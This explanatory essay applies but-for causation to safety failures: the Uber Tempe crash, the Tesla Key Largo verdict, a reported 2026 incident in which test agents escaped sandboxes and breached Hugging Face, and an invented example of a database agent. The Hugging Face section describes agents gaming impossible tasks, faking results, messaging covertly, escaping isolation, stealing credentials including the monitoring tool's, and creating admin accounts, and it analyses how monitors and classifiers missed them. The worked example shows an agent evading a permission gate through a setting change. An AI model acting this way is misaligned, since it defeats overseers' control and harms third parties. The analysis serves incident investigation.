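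All of this assumes that the Volvo equipment would have worked alongside Uber's system. If Uber had left it on that night, the two sets of radars might have interfered with each other. After the crash, Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide when each system should control the brakes. By December 2018, both Volvo systems stayed on during automated driving. We should therefore compare what happened with a case in which Uber did this work before testing on public roads, not one in which someone just switched the Volvo equipment on before the trip.

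Uber ran its own simulation with software from September 2018, which identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to prevent the crash. This simulation is weaker evidence than the Volvo one of what Uber could have done in March, because Uber's engineers had changed the software after learning how the crash happened, whereas the Volvo equipment was already in the car.

### The human supervisor as the stronger check

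An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash too. The NTSB acknowledged that such an operator might have missed the pedestrian at first, because the car was still leaving a curve when the radar detected her. It estimated that the operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view.

The actual operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no interaction then.

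People are poor at watching for rare failures in a machine that usually works. The operator in Tempe had completed the route in automated mode 73 times. The NTSB calls the resulting lapse in monitoring automation complacency, and cites research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rarer. Improving an automated system can therefore make its human supervisor less reliable. An engineer who multiplies the failure rate of the automation by the failure rate of a fully attentive driver will underestimate the risk, because the driver's failure rate depends on how often the automation fails.

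Uber's decisions made the operator more important and also harder to rely on. Until the autumn of 2017, a second person sat in the front passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then removed the second person, partly to put more cars on the road, and had the operator record events on a tablet. The second person could also notice dangers, and a colleague's presence might have discouraged the operator from watching television. Uber had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers.

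In the Tempe crash, the human operator was supposed to be the stronger check, and Uber thought it could do without Volvo's automatic braking as a backup. An alert driver can handle many situations that automatic braking cannot, but Volvo's equipment could detect this danger, and boredom does not affect it. Uber compared the braking with an operator who followed instructions, when it should have compared it with its actual operators, whose attention could lapse after months of watching a car drive itself.

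### Why the NTSB named the operator

The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

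The NTSB did not mention the disabled Volvo equipment by name in either list. In a separate finding, it said that switching the equipment off without fully replacing it "removed a layer of safety redundancy" and increased the risk. The agency presumably considered the decision part of Uber's inadequate risk assessment, but someone who reads only the probable cause and contributing factors would not learn that the car had a second braking system.

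Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, agrees with most of the NTSB's analysis but calls its conclusion "nothing short of astonishing". The NTSB explained at length that people cannot watch a reliable machine attentively for long, then named a person who had failed to do so as the probable cause. Green argues that Uber had far more time and knowledge to prevent the crash than the operator did. He also objects that the NTSB's list of contributing factors omits the automated system's failures, such as its late alert.

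Green suggests that safety agencies tend to treat whoever had the last chance to prevent an accident as its cause, and to call everything earlier a contributing factor. That fits the operator at Tempe, but not every case. As Green points out, the pedestrian also could have avoided the collision until the end, and the NTSB put her among the contributing factors. The NTSB's 2026 finding on the Washington collision began the probable cause with the FAA's placement of a helicopter route, a decision made long before the flight.

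The NTSB named the operator because monitoring was her primary task, she would probably have had time to act if she had been doing it, and her distraction was deliberate. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote in a concurring statement that "humans, who had the ability to prevent the crash, did not." The Board adopted the finding without amendment, according to Eckert Seamans' *NTSB Shares Investigation Findings and Recommendations Regarding March 2018 Uber ATG Fatality* (2019).

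These are good reasons to call the operator's inattention a cause. Complacency explains why her attention would wander, but it is a weaker excuse for watching a television show, because Uber prohibited phone use. Uber caught 18 operators breaking that rule in the 11 months to February 2018, but it checked so rarely that it may have missed others.

They are weaker reasons for ranking her above Uber. Her inattention passes the but-for test, and Uber's decision to run without working emergency braking very probably does too. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, seemed to rank the company first when he opened the meeting that adopted the finding. TTNews (2019) quotes him as calling the failures of both the operator and the automated system "symptoms of a deeper problem, the ineffective safety culture that existed at the time". A two-part finding, like the one for Dallas, would have matched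 that description better.

### The crash at Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. According to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

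Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a summary of the case, says that Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians. But McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic braking.

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. Wright faults the car's design for having no way to ensure that the driver kept his eyes on the road and for letting him override the brakes when a collision was imminent. The plaintiffs also said that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was, according to Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*.

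In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent at fault and McGee 67 per cent. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), citing Electrek, puts Tesla's share of the damages at about $243 million: about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which were against Tesla alone.

### Which failures made the difference?

Wright thinks the jury was right to find that both Tesla and McGee caused the harm. He applies the but-for test to three omissions:

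- McGee's failure to watch the road and brake was a cause if paying attention would have given him enough time to stop.
- Tesla's failure to make the car stop for an obstruction was a cause.
- Tesla's failure to make McGee watch the road was a cause only if he would then have noticed the danger and braked in time.

The last condition is necessary because monitoring can only restore the driver's attention, and the driver still has to brake. The table shows how the result depends on whether McGee would have braked in time once he was looking at the road.

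| What changes | He would have braked in time | He would not have braked in time |
|---|---|---|
| McGee watches the road | No crash | Crash |
| Monitoring makes McGee watch the road | No crash | Crash |
| The car stops itself despite the accelerator | No crash | No crash |

Whether McGee's inattention caused the crash and whether the lack of monitoring did therefore both depend on whether the crash would have been avoided if he had been looking. If Tesla argues that it would have been, it also makes most of the plaintiffs' case on monitoring. Tesla can still argue that no practical monitoring system would have made him look up soon enough.

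That argument needs evidence about timing. At 62 mph, a car travels about 91 feet per second, so it would go more than 270 feet if a system waited three seconds before alerting an inattentive driver. A driver bent over to reach a phone might also need longer to recover than one glancing at a screen. Suppose, for illustration, that there was an 80 per cent chance of an alert in time, an 80 per cent chance that McGee would then have looked up, and, if he did, an 80 per cent chance that he would have braked soon enough. The chance of monitoring preventing the crash would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. That would just meet a civil court's standard of proof, but not the ATSB's.

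Wright states no similar condition for the braking, but his conclusion partly depends on how he describes the omission. If it is a failure to make the car stop, correcting it stops the car by definition. An investigator needs to know whether a braking system that Tesla could have built would have stopped this car at this speed. The Volvo system at Tempe, for example, could prevent a collision with a stationary vehicle only at speeds up to 31 mph. Above that, it could only reduce the impact. Autopilot may have had more time to brake because it had detected the stop sign, and even slowing the car might have saved a life. But nothing equivalent to Volvo's 20 simulations shows how much difference braking would have made at Key Largo.

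The override is also harder to judge than an alarm that has failed. Automatic braking sometimes reacts to dangers that do not exist, and a driver who can't override it might be unable to accelerate out of the path of a lorry. Uber had restricted automatic braking at Tempe because it worried about false alarms. A narrower change would be to ignore the accelerator only when the driver is not looking at the road, but the car lacked the monitoring needed to detect this.

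Wright distinguishes Key Largo from *Saunders*. In his current view, the bad brakes in *Saunders* would already have made braking impossible. Tesla made its design choices long before McGee dropped his phone, but those choices did not prevent him from braking. The crash still depended on what he did, so Wright treats his failure and Tesla's as operating at the same time. The same reasoning applies to Tempe, where the operator could have stopped the car even though the Volvo equipment was off.

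### Tesla's case that the driver was the sole cause

Tesla argues on appeal that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). This is plausible because McGee stopped watching the road, kept his foot on the accelerator and drove through a junction at about 62 mph. If he had done any of these things differently, the crash might not have happened.

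But McGee could be a cause without being the only one. To establish that he was the only one, Tesla has to show that neither better monitoring nor better braking would have prevented the harm, or that the law did not require it to provide them. The second argument is about duty rather than causation. In *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes this argument, asking the court to reject a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". Kang's *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (2026) reports that a manufacturers' association similarly argues that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving.

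Driver inattention was a foreseeable problem with partly automated cars. The NTSB attributed a 2016 crash at Williston, Florida, partly to the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation. It then recommended that six manufacturers of such cars find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged and to alert those who were not. A recommendation does not create a legal duty, but it makes it harder to argue that a manufacturer could not have anticipated a distracted driver.

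The plaintiffs' claim that Tesla misled McGee would also connect his failure to Tesla's. If he reached for the phone because he thought the car would stop by itself, Tesla's description of Autopilot helped cause his inattention, much as 73 uneventful laps may have made the operator at Tempe less attentive. But people also reach for dropped phones in cars with no automation, so the plaintiffs need evidence that McGee's beliefs about Autopilot affected what he did.

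The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026. Electrek reports that she found the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and several groups filed briefs supporting the company in July. The plaintiffs had filed their reply by September. In November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict.

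### What 33 per cent measures

A court that divides responsibility first decides whether each party was negligent or sold a defective product, and whether this was a cause of the harm. Each answer is yes or no, and several parties can be found to have caused the harm. The jury then divides the fault among those parties, in shares that add up to 100 per cent. This lets a court recognise several causes without making one party pay for everything. If it could choose only one, it would have to ignore either McGee's recklessness or Tesla's design.

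The percentage is mainly a judgement about how badly each party behaved. A jury may also consider how closely each party's conduct was connected to the harm, but nobody can tell from the percentage how much each consideration contributed. Tesla's share does not mean that it caused a third of the crash. An attentive driver would have prevented the whole collision, and so would better braking if it would have stopped the car.

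The 33 per cent figure also does not mean that a better design had a 33 per cent chance of preventing the crash. That chance is the probability of necessity, which must exceed 50 per cent for a civil court to call a failure a but-for cause. The chances for several causes can add up to more than 100 per cent. For example, there could be a 90 per cent chance that an attentive McGee would have stopped and an 80 per cent chance that better braking would have stopped the car, because each figure describes a different change to the same events. Shares of fault cannot total more than 100 per cent, so the jury could not assign 90 per cent to McGee and 80 per cent to Tesla.

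If the jury had also assigned 20 per cent of the fault to whoever designed the junction, the shares for Tesla and McGee would have had to fall by 20 points in total, but the chance that better braking would have stopped the car would have stayed the same.

The percentage has a large effect on how much Tesla pays. If the $43 million is Tesla's 33 per cent share, the jury valued the plaintiffs' total losses at about $130 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to cancel the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网科技. That limit would cut the punitive award by about $71 million if it were based on Tesla's share (3 × $43 million = $129 million), but by nothing if it were based on the total losses (3 × $130 million = $390 million).

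The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, and points out that the jury found the driver "primarily responsible". His larger share of the fault may be relevant to how much Tesla deserves to be punished, but it is not evidence that the crash would still have happened with a better design.

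## Alerts that fired and safeguards that were off in the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI had left several safeguards off, much as Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking at Tempe. But its security monitoring was on and raised two alerts before the intrusion. Staff investigated both, and after the second they paused the tests, made repairs and restarted them. Anyone who thinks that one of the missing safeguards would have prevented the intrusion therefore has to explain why staff would have responded better to another warning.

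OpenAI published the main account, a technical report, in August 2026. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed with one another were among those 198. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards.

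METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

### The state of each protection

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that for this test were supposed to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other. But every agent could use an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service that let them reach the internet, and they also used it to leave each other messages. This was a common-cause failure, because both kinds of isolation failed through the same shared service.

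OpenAI had deliberately switched off its production classifiers, which detect and block dangerous cybersecurity work, because they would have kept it from measuring a model's full hacking ability. The agents also ran without two protections that OpenAI uses in its products: standing instructions to stay within bounds, and "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they run.

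OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. According to OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company used these monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations.

The security monitoring was working, and it raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. OpenAI has disclosed no alert between 8 and 13 July, when the agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face.

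### What followed each warning

| Date | Warning | Response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | The leaders who handle the July incident do not learn of the board or its significance | Agents keep using the board and the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious network activity | Responders trace it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | Agents overload the package service, which fails on 4 July |
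| 5 July | An alert follows the failure | Staff rebuild the service and block the known flaw; tests resume on 7 July | Agents reach the internet again on 8 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flags unusual account activity | Staff begin stopping the runs five and a half hours later | On 20 July, OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

OpenAI does not explain the advice of 27 June. A hacking test naturally produces activity that looks like hacking, so the staff may have seen the alert as a sign that the test was running normally. Operators at Texas City treated their 72 per cent alarm similarly. But the responders had also found the message board, which was not supposed to be part of the test.

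The failure of the service may have done more than the monitoring to prompt the 5 July alert. OpenAI's main text says its monitoring systems triggered an alert, while its timeline says responders noticed unusual activity as they restored the service. The responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They removed the credentials that all the agents shared, blocked the flaw and restricted the requests agents could make.

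The repairs worked only briefly. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. The earliest run that METR reviewed started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Agents found a different flaw, and OpenAI's timeline shows them back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

At OpenAI, the response link seems to have broken between two groups of staff, whereas at the process plants it ran from an alarm to an operator or a valve. The staff who responded on 27 June knew about the message board, but the leaders who dealt with the next alert, eight days later, did not. Those leaders fixed a flaw in the service without knowing that agents in separate runs had been showing each other how to exploit it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company at first understood even the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security issue, and only later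 as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43 agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff must pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If they had followed this rule on 19 July, they would have paused the runs at about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets. However, they might have paused the wrong agents, because a second test run was also attacking OpenAI's systems that day.

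Containment then took several days. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, so they contacted Hugging Face and learned that both companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the research model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July it found one more version and shut that down too.

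### Would an earlier response have prevented the intrusion?

OpenAI's report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its summary says "should have", which also admits a failing. Neither says that an earlier response would have prevented the intrusion. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, adds that claim. Whether it is justified depends on what the response would have been.

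Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) includes the 27 June decision to let the run continue among the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. That decision was probably not a but-for cause of the intrusion by itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that began on or after 7 July, so stopping the earlier run would have helped only if it had led to better containment by then. The events of 5 to 7 July suggest that staff would have repaired the known flaw and restarted. That repair failed within hours of the restart, and the same repair a week earlier would probably have failed too.

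A response in late May could have changed the model as well as the network. OpenAI says the research model trained while the message board and the unintended internet access existed, and that training sometimes rewarded agents for probing out-of-bounds systems. Serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common during one training run. If OpenAI had closed the board in May, the model might have been less inclined to build another. But OpenAI thinks the habit began with legitimate training in teamwork, and it has not shown how much of the harmful learning happened after the team's discovery. The published evidence does not show whether a response in May would have been enough.

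The restart on 7 July is easier to judge. It passes the but-for test, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have been running if OpenAI had not restarted the tests. During a longer pause, the leaders would have had good reason to remove the package service from the test environment, as OpenAI did after 20 July. People at OpenAI already knew about the message board and the earlier internet access, and on 5 July responders found that agents had controlled the service. Removing it would have closed the route that the agents took to the internet. If staff had used the pause only to check the same repair again, it would just have postponed the intrusion.

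OpenAI accepts part of this criticism in its summary, saying that weaknesses in how staff responded to and escalated early signs "contributed to this incident".

### The attacks on OpenAI's own systems

OpenAI's report covers the agents' attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure in a separate section and says they did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. This must be right for the events of 19 July, because the intrusion had ended six days earlier.

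The other episode began on 9 July, when agents tried to make the test system load an altered copy of a target program, the software an agent has to break into. OpenAI found the altered copy in storage but no evidence that anything had run it. Nothing in OpenAI's timeline suggests that the agents needed it to enter Hugging Face.

The link between the agents' reasons for the two attacks is harder to dismiss. METR describes replacing the targets as one of the agents' main joint projects, and says that the Hugging Face attack grew out of these projects. One coordinating agent sent others to search Hugging Face's systems for a way to complete the replacement. They found none, and METR thinks the main motive was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so the effect was probably small. (The agents wanted to fool a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not even make. They could have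 passed with the answers they already had.)

Whether the statement is right also depends on what OpenAI counts as its own infrastructure. The agents had to compromise OpenAI's package service before they could reach Hugging Face. OpenAI describes that compromise elsewhere in the report, as part of the intrusion. So the statement is right about the episodes in that section, but it would be wrong if applied to all of the agents' attacks on OpenAI's systems.

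### What OpenAI's replays show

OpenAI has run replay tests on two of the missing safeguards. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. OpenAI also says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

These results concern detection, but auto-review comes closer to prevention because in normal use it either blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it. If it blocks the action, nobody has to respond, as with the automatic shutdown at Buncefield. But the replay does not show what the agents would have done next. Agents usually try something else when an action fails, and these agents had already found a second way out after OpenAI closed the first.

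The chain-of-thought monitor would have needed a person to respond to its page. The first confirmed disclosure of data from Hugging Face's servers came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. If that counts as the breach, the page would have arrived more than 24 hours earlier. That would have given staff enough time, since on 19 July they took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. But they might not have decided to stop them. On 27 June, the on-call staff let the run continue even though responders had correctly traced the activity to the agents.

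A page from the new monitor would have been more informative than the June alert, because the agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task. One noted, "This is arguably unauthorized." Staff would have found that harder to mistake for an ordinary part of a hacking test. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule would make a pause even more likely, but the rule did not exist in July, so an investigator who assumes both the new monitor and the new rule is changing two things at once. The investigator also has to combine the result of the replay with the chance that staff would respond, as in the constructed example that follows.

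Hindsight may also have influenced the test. OpenAI says that after the incident it improved its monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved, but it does not say whether the replay used the improved version. If it did, the result resembles Uber's simulation with software that its engineers had changed after the Tempe crash. A fairer test would run OpenAI's early July monitor on these records. To find out how well the improved version works, OpenAI could try it on incidents that nobody used to improve it.

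OpenAI also has not published how often either system would raise a false alarm. METR says that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. With 20,000 agents, a monitor that wrongly flagged one run in a thousand would page the staff 20 times, and they might then discount a correct alert, as controllers in Washington had reason to discount their conflict alert.

Replays also depend on accurate records, and these agents tried to falsify theirs. METR found faked results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed (about 7 per cent). OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors, though the two statements may refer to different records. The fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, and the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. The problem is therefore probably more serious for auto-review,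 which checks actions, than for a monitor that reads reasoning.

Another experiment avoids some of these problems. OpenAI ran the test afresh instead of replaying old records, so the agents could adapt, which makes the results better evidence of what might have happened. With the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by as much as a factor of 100. Even a hundredfold drop would leave 7 attackers out of 700. This estimate is crude because agents recruited one another, and a group of 7 might never have formed. But a few agents might still have done harm, since one agent started the main message board and one agent found the way to extract the first data from Hugging Face.

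### Which failures made a difference?

The table applies the but-for test and also the looser international definition of a contributing factor.

| Protection | State | But-for cause? | Contributing factor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Defeated | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation of agents from one another | Defeated | Cannot be judged | Yes |
| Production classifiers | Off by design | Probably | Yes |
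| Product instructions and auto-review | Not in use | Cannot be judged | Yes |
| Chain-of-thought monitors | Not running on these tests | Cannot be judged | Probably |
| Security monitoring, 8 to 13 July | On, with no reported alert | Cannot be judged | Probably |
| Response to the late-May sighting | Leaders not aware in July | Cannot be judged | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
| Response to the 27 June alert | Run continued | Probably not | Possibly |
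| Response to the 5 July alert | Partial repair, then restart | Yes | Yes |
| Response to the 19 July alert | Containment | No, the intrusion was over | No |

Internet isolation is the clearest case, because agents with no route to the internet could not have reached Hugging Face. It is less clear whether isolating the agents from one another would have prevented the intrusion. METR thinks the agents together achieved things none of them could have achieved alone, but it does not say that breaking into Hugging Face was one of these. The agent that found the first working Hugging Face credentials was probably following up on a request on the message board.

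Whether having the classifiers off caused the intrusion depends on how the investigator imagines them being on, as with Volvo's braking at Tempe. OpenAI says they would have flagged the agents' work on the test as unsafe, so leaving them fully on would probably have prevented the intrusion, but OpenAI would have lost the measurement it wanted. A more useful comparison is a test in which the classifiers allowed attacks on the assigned target and blocked attacks on anything else. OpenAI has not reported trying this. METR thought the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the actions in the attack, though assessing the classifiers was outside its remit.

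Switching the classifiers off was reasonable only if something else would stop an agent that left the test. OpenAI relied on the sandbox for this. Once the agents were out, no other safeguard described in OpenAI's account would have stopped them automatically, so stopping them depended on the security monitoring and the people who received its alerts.

The security monitoring raised no alerts between 8 and 13 July, and this is the hardest failure to assess. OpenAI does not say whether the tool could have detected the new escape route, or whether it recorded activity below the alert threshold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls the monitoring inadequate and notes that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. That criticism of detection is fair, but an alert on 9 July would have gone to an organisation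 that had just investigated a similar problem and decided it was safe to continue.

### What outsiders could check

Forlini also criticises OpenAI's report for omitting the prompt that started the agents, all computer code, and the messages between agents that OpenAI staff had already shown at a conference. Other documents fill some of these gaps. OpenAI's own summary quotes several messages, and METR says each agent was instructed to use only one specified weakness.

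Other omissions matter more for deciding what caused the intrusion. OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons for letting the June run continue, or what the people who approved the July restart had been told. It has not said how many runs it used in its replay of auto-review, or how it chose them. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security firm IANS, reports that the firm's experts also thought broader questions about standards and governance remained unanswered.

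METR's review is good evidence of what the agents did, but it does not confirm OpenAI's statements about alerts, responses or replays. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The review therefore did not cover the late-May sighting or the 19 July alert. It also did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from theirs, although METR says it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. The reviewers also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts.

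California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, and the case may reveal more. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports his argument that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision. This argument focuses on the decision to run the tests more than on any single alert. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News, the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but made only 27 of them public. If so, records of how staff handled the other incidents could help show what they would have done with an earlier warning in July.

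## A worked example of an AI agent with one monitor down

OpenAI has not published enough evidence to calculate how much any one missing safeguard mattered in July. An invented case, in which investigators have all the records they want, shows how they would do the calculation and how easily the result can change.

A photo-printing company uses an AI agent to maintain its customer database. One night the agent has to remove duplicate accounts. It wrongly assumes that accounts with the same surname and address are duplicates, and 40,000 customer records disappear, along with the photographs those customers had stored. The company has three protections:

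- A permission gate, which is an ordinary program, holds certain commands until a person approves them.
- For human sign-off, the employee on duty reads each held command and approves or rejects it.
- A reviewer, which is a language model made by another company, reads the agent's planned actions and flags suspicious ones to the staff on duty, who can stop them.

That night the gate was running and the employee was at her desk. The reviewer was down because of a faulty update from its maker, and the company had configured the agent to continue when the reviewer did not respond.

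In variant A, the agent issues an ordinary delete command. The gate holds it and displays "Delete 40,000 duplicate accounts?" The employee, who sees dozens of similar prompts a day, approves this one within 15 seconds. In variant B, the agent marks the accounts as inactive and shortens how long the database keeps inactive accounts, so the database deletes them automatically. The gate's rules cover delete commands but not this setting, so nobody receives a prompt.

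### The but-for test in both variants

In variant A, the employee's approval passes the but-for test, because the records would have survived if she had rejected the command. Whether the reviewer's failure passes depends on what she would have learned from a flag. She already knew that the agent wanted to delete 40,000 accounts, and she approved because she believed they were duplicates. The agent wrote the text on her screen, so her check started from the agent's mistake.

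Suppose the investigators run the repaired reviewer 100 times on the recorded command. It flags the command 80 times. Sixty of those flags warn only that the deletion is large, which the employee already knew from the gate. The other 20 warn that many of the accounts have recent orders. Suppose also that the employee would have ignored the repeated warning, but would have rejected the command half the time after learning about the orders. A working reviewer would then have had a 10 per cent chance of preventing the loss (0.2 × 0.5), so the reviewer's failure was very probably not a but-for cause.

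In variant B, the employee was a working monitor only in the sense that she was available. The gap in the gate's rules may also fail the but-for test, even though it looks like the obvious cause. Without the gap, she would have received a prompt, as she did in variant A, where she approved it. The gap was a cause only if she would have been more careful with an unfamiliar prompt about a database setting than with a familiar one about duplicates.

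The reviewer matters more in variant B, because its flag would have been the only warning anyone received.

### Estimating the chance of prevention

A language model can respond differently to the same text, so one replay is not enough. For variant B, the investigators again run the reviewer 100 times on the recorded actions, and it flags the setting change 80 times. As with OpenAI's replay, this measures only detection. According to the company's records, staff stopped 20 of the last 40 actions the reviewer flagged. The chance that a working reviewer would have prevented the loss is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4.

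Both figures come from samples. With 80 flags in 100 replays, a standard 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 71 to 87 per cent, which puts the chance of prevention between 0.36 and 0.43. With 20 stops in 40 flags, the interval is about 35 to 65 per cent, which puts the chance of prevention between 0.28 and 0.52. Another thousand replays would be easy to run, but they would not reduce the larger uncertainty about how staff respond to flags.

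Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, ran a similar replay test on a simulated self-driving car. They recorded trips without a safety monitor until the car crashed, then repeated each trip with the monitor on. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car and kept it from meeting the same danger. The photo company's investigators have the same problem. If they replay the whole evening, the reviewer might flag something harmless at nine o'clock, and staff might pause the agent for the night. That would have saved the records by luck, but it would not show whether the reviewer can recognise a bad deletion.

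Terrosi and colleagues define a monitor's coverage as the share of crashes it prevents. They found that training the car to drive better could reduce the monitor's coverage, and could even make the car as a whole less safe, because the remaining dangers may be ones the monitor cannot handle. Suppose an old agent attempts 100 harmful actions a year and the reviewer's flags stop 80, so 20 do damage. A better agent attempts only 30, but the flags stop just 5, so 25 do damage. The 0.4 in the worked example therefore applies only to this agent and this reviewer, and the company could not assume the same figure after upgrading either.

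The company could also have made the agent wait until the reviewer was back. If the agent had tried the same change the next morning, the chance of prevention would still have been 0.4, because the reviewer would have faced the same action and the staff would have faced the same decision. Waiting would have raised the chance above 0.4 only if someone had used the time to check the job.

### The probability of necessity

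The 0.4 is an estimate of the probability of necessity, which Judea Pearl defined in 1999. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, write it as:

PN = P(Y<sub>x′</sub> = false | X = true, Y = true)

X means "the reviewer is down" and Y means "the records are lost". Y<sub>x′</sub> stands for whether the records would be lost if the reviewer were up, and the vertical bar means "given that". So PN is the probability that a working reviewer would have saved the records, given that it was down and they were lost.

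Nobody can observe this directly, because no job runs both with and without the reviewer. But under two assumptions, the company can calculate it from ordinary loss rates:

PN = (P(y | x) − P(y | x′)) / P(y | x) = 1 − 1/RR

P(y | x) is the loss rate when the reviewer is down, P(y | x′) is the loss rate when it is up, and RR, the relative risk, is the first divided by the second. Suppose 5 per cent of large clean-up jobs lose records when the reviewer is down and 3 per cent when it is up. Then PN is (0.05 − 0.03) / 0.05, which is again 0.4. A working reviewer would have prevented two out of every five losses during an outage.

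The two methods agree here because of the numbers chosen for the example. In a real investigation they would probably differ, because the loss rates average over many kinds of mistake and the replay covers only one. When they differ, the replay is usually better evidence about this loss, and the loss rates are better evidence of whether the reviewer is worth running.

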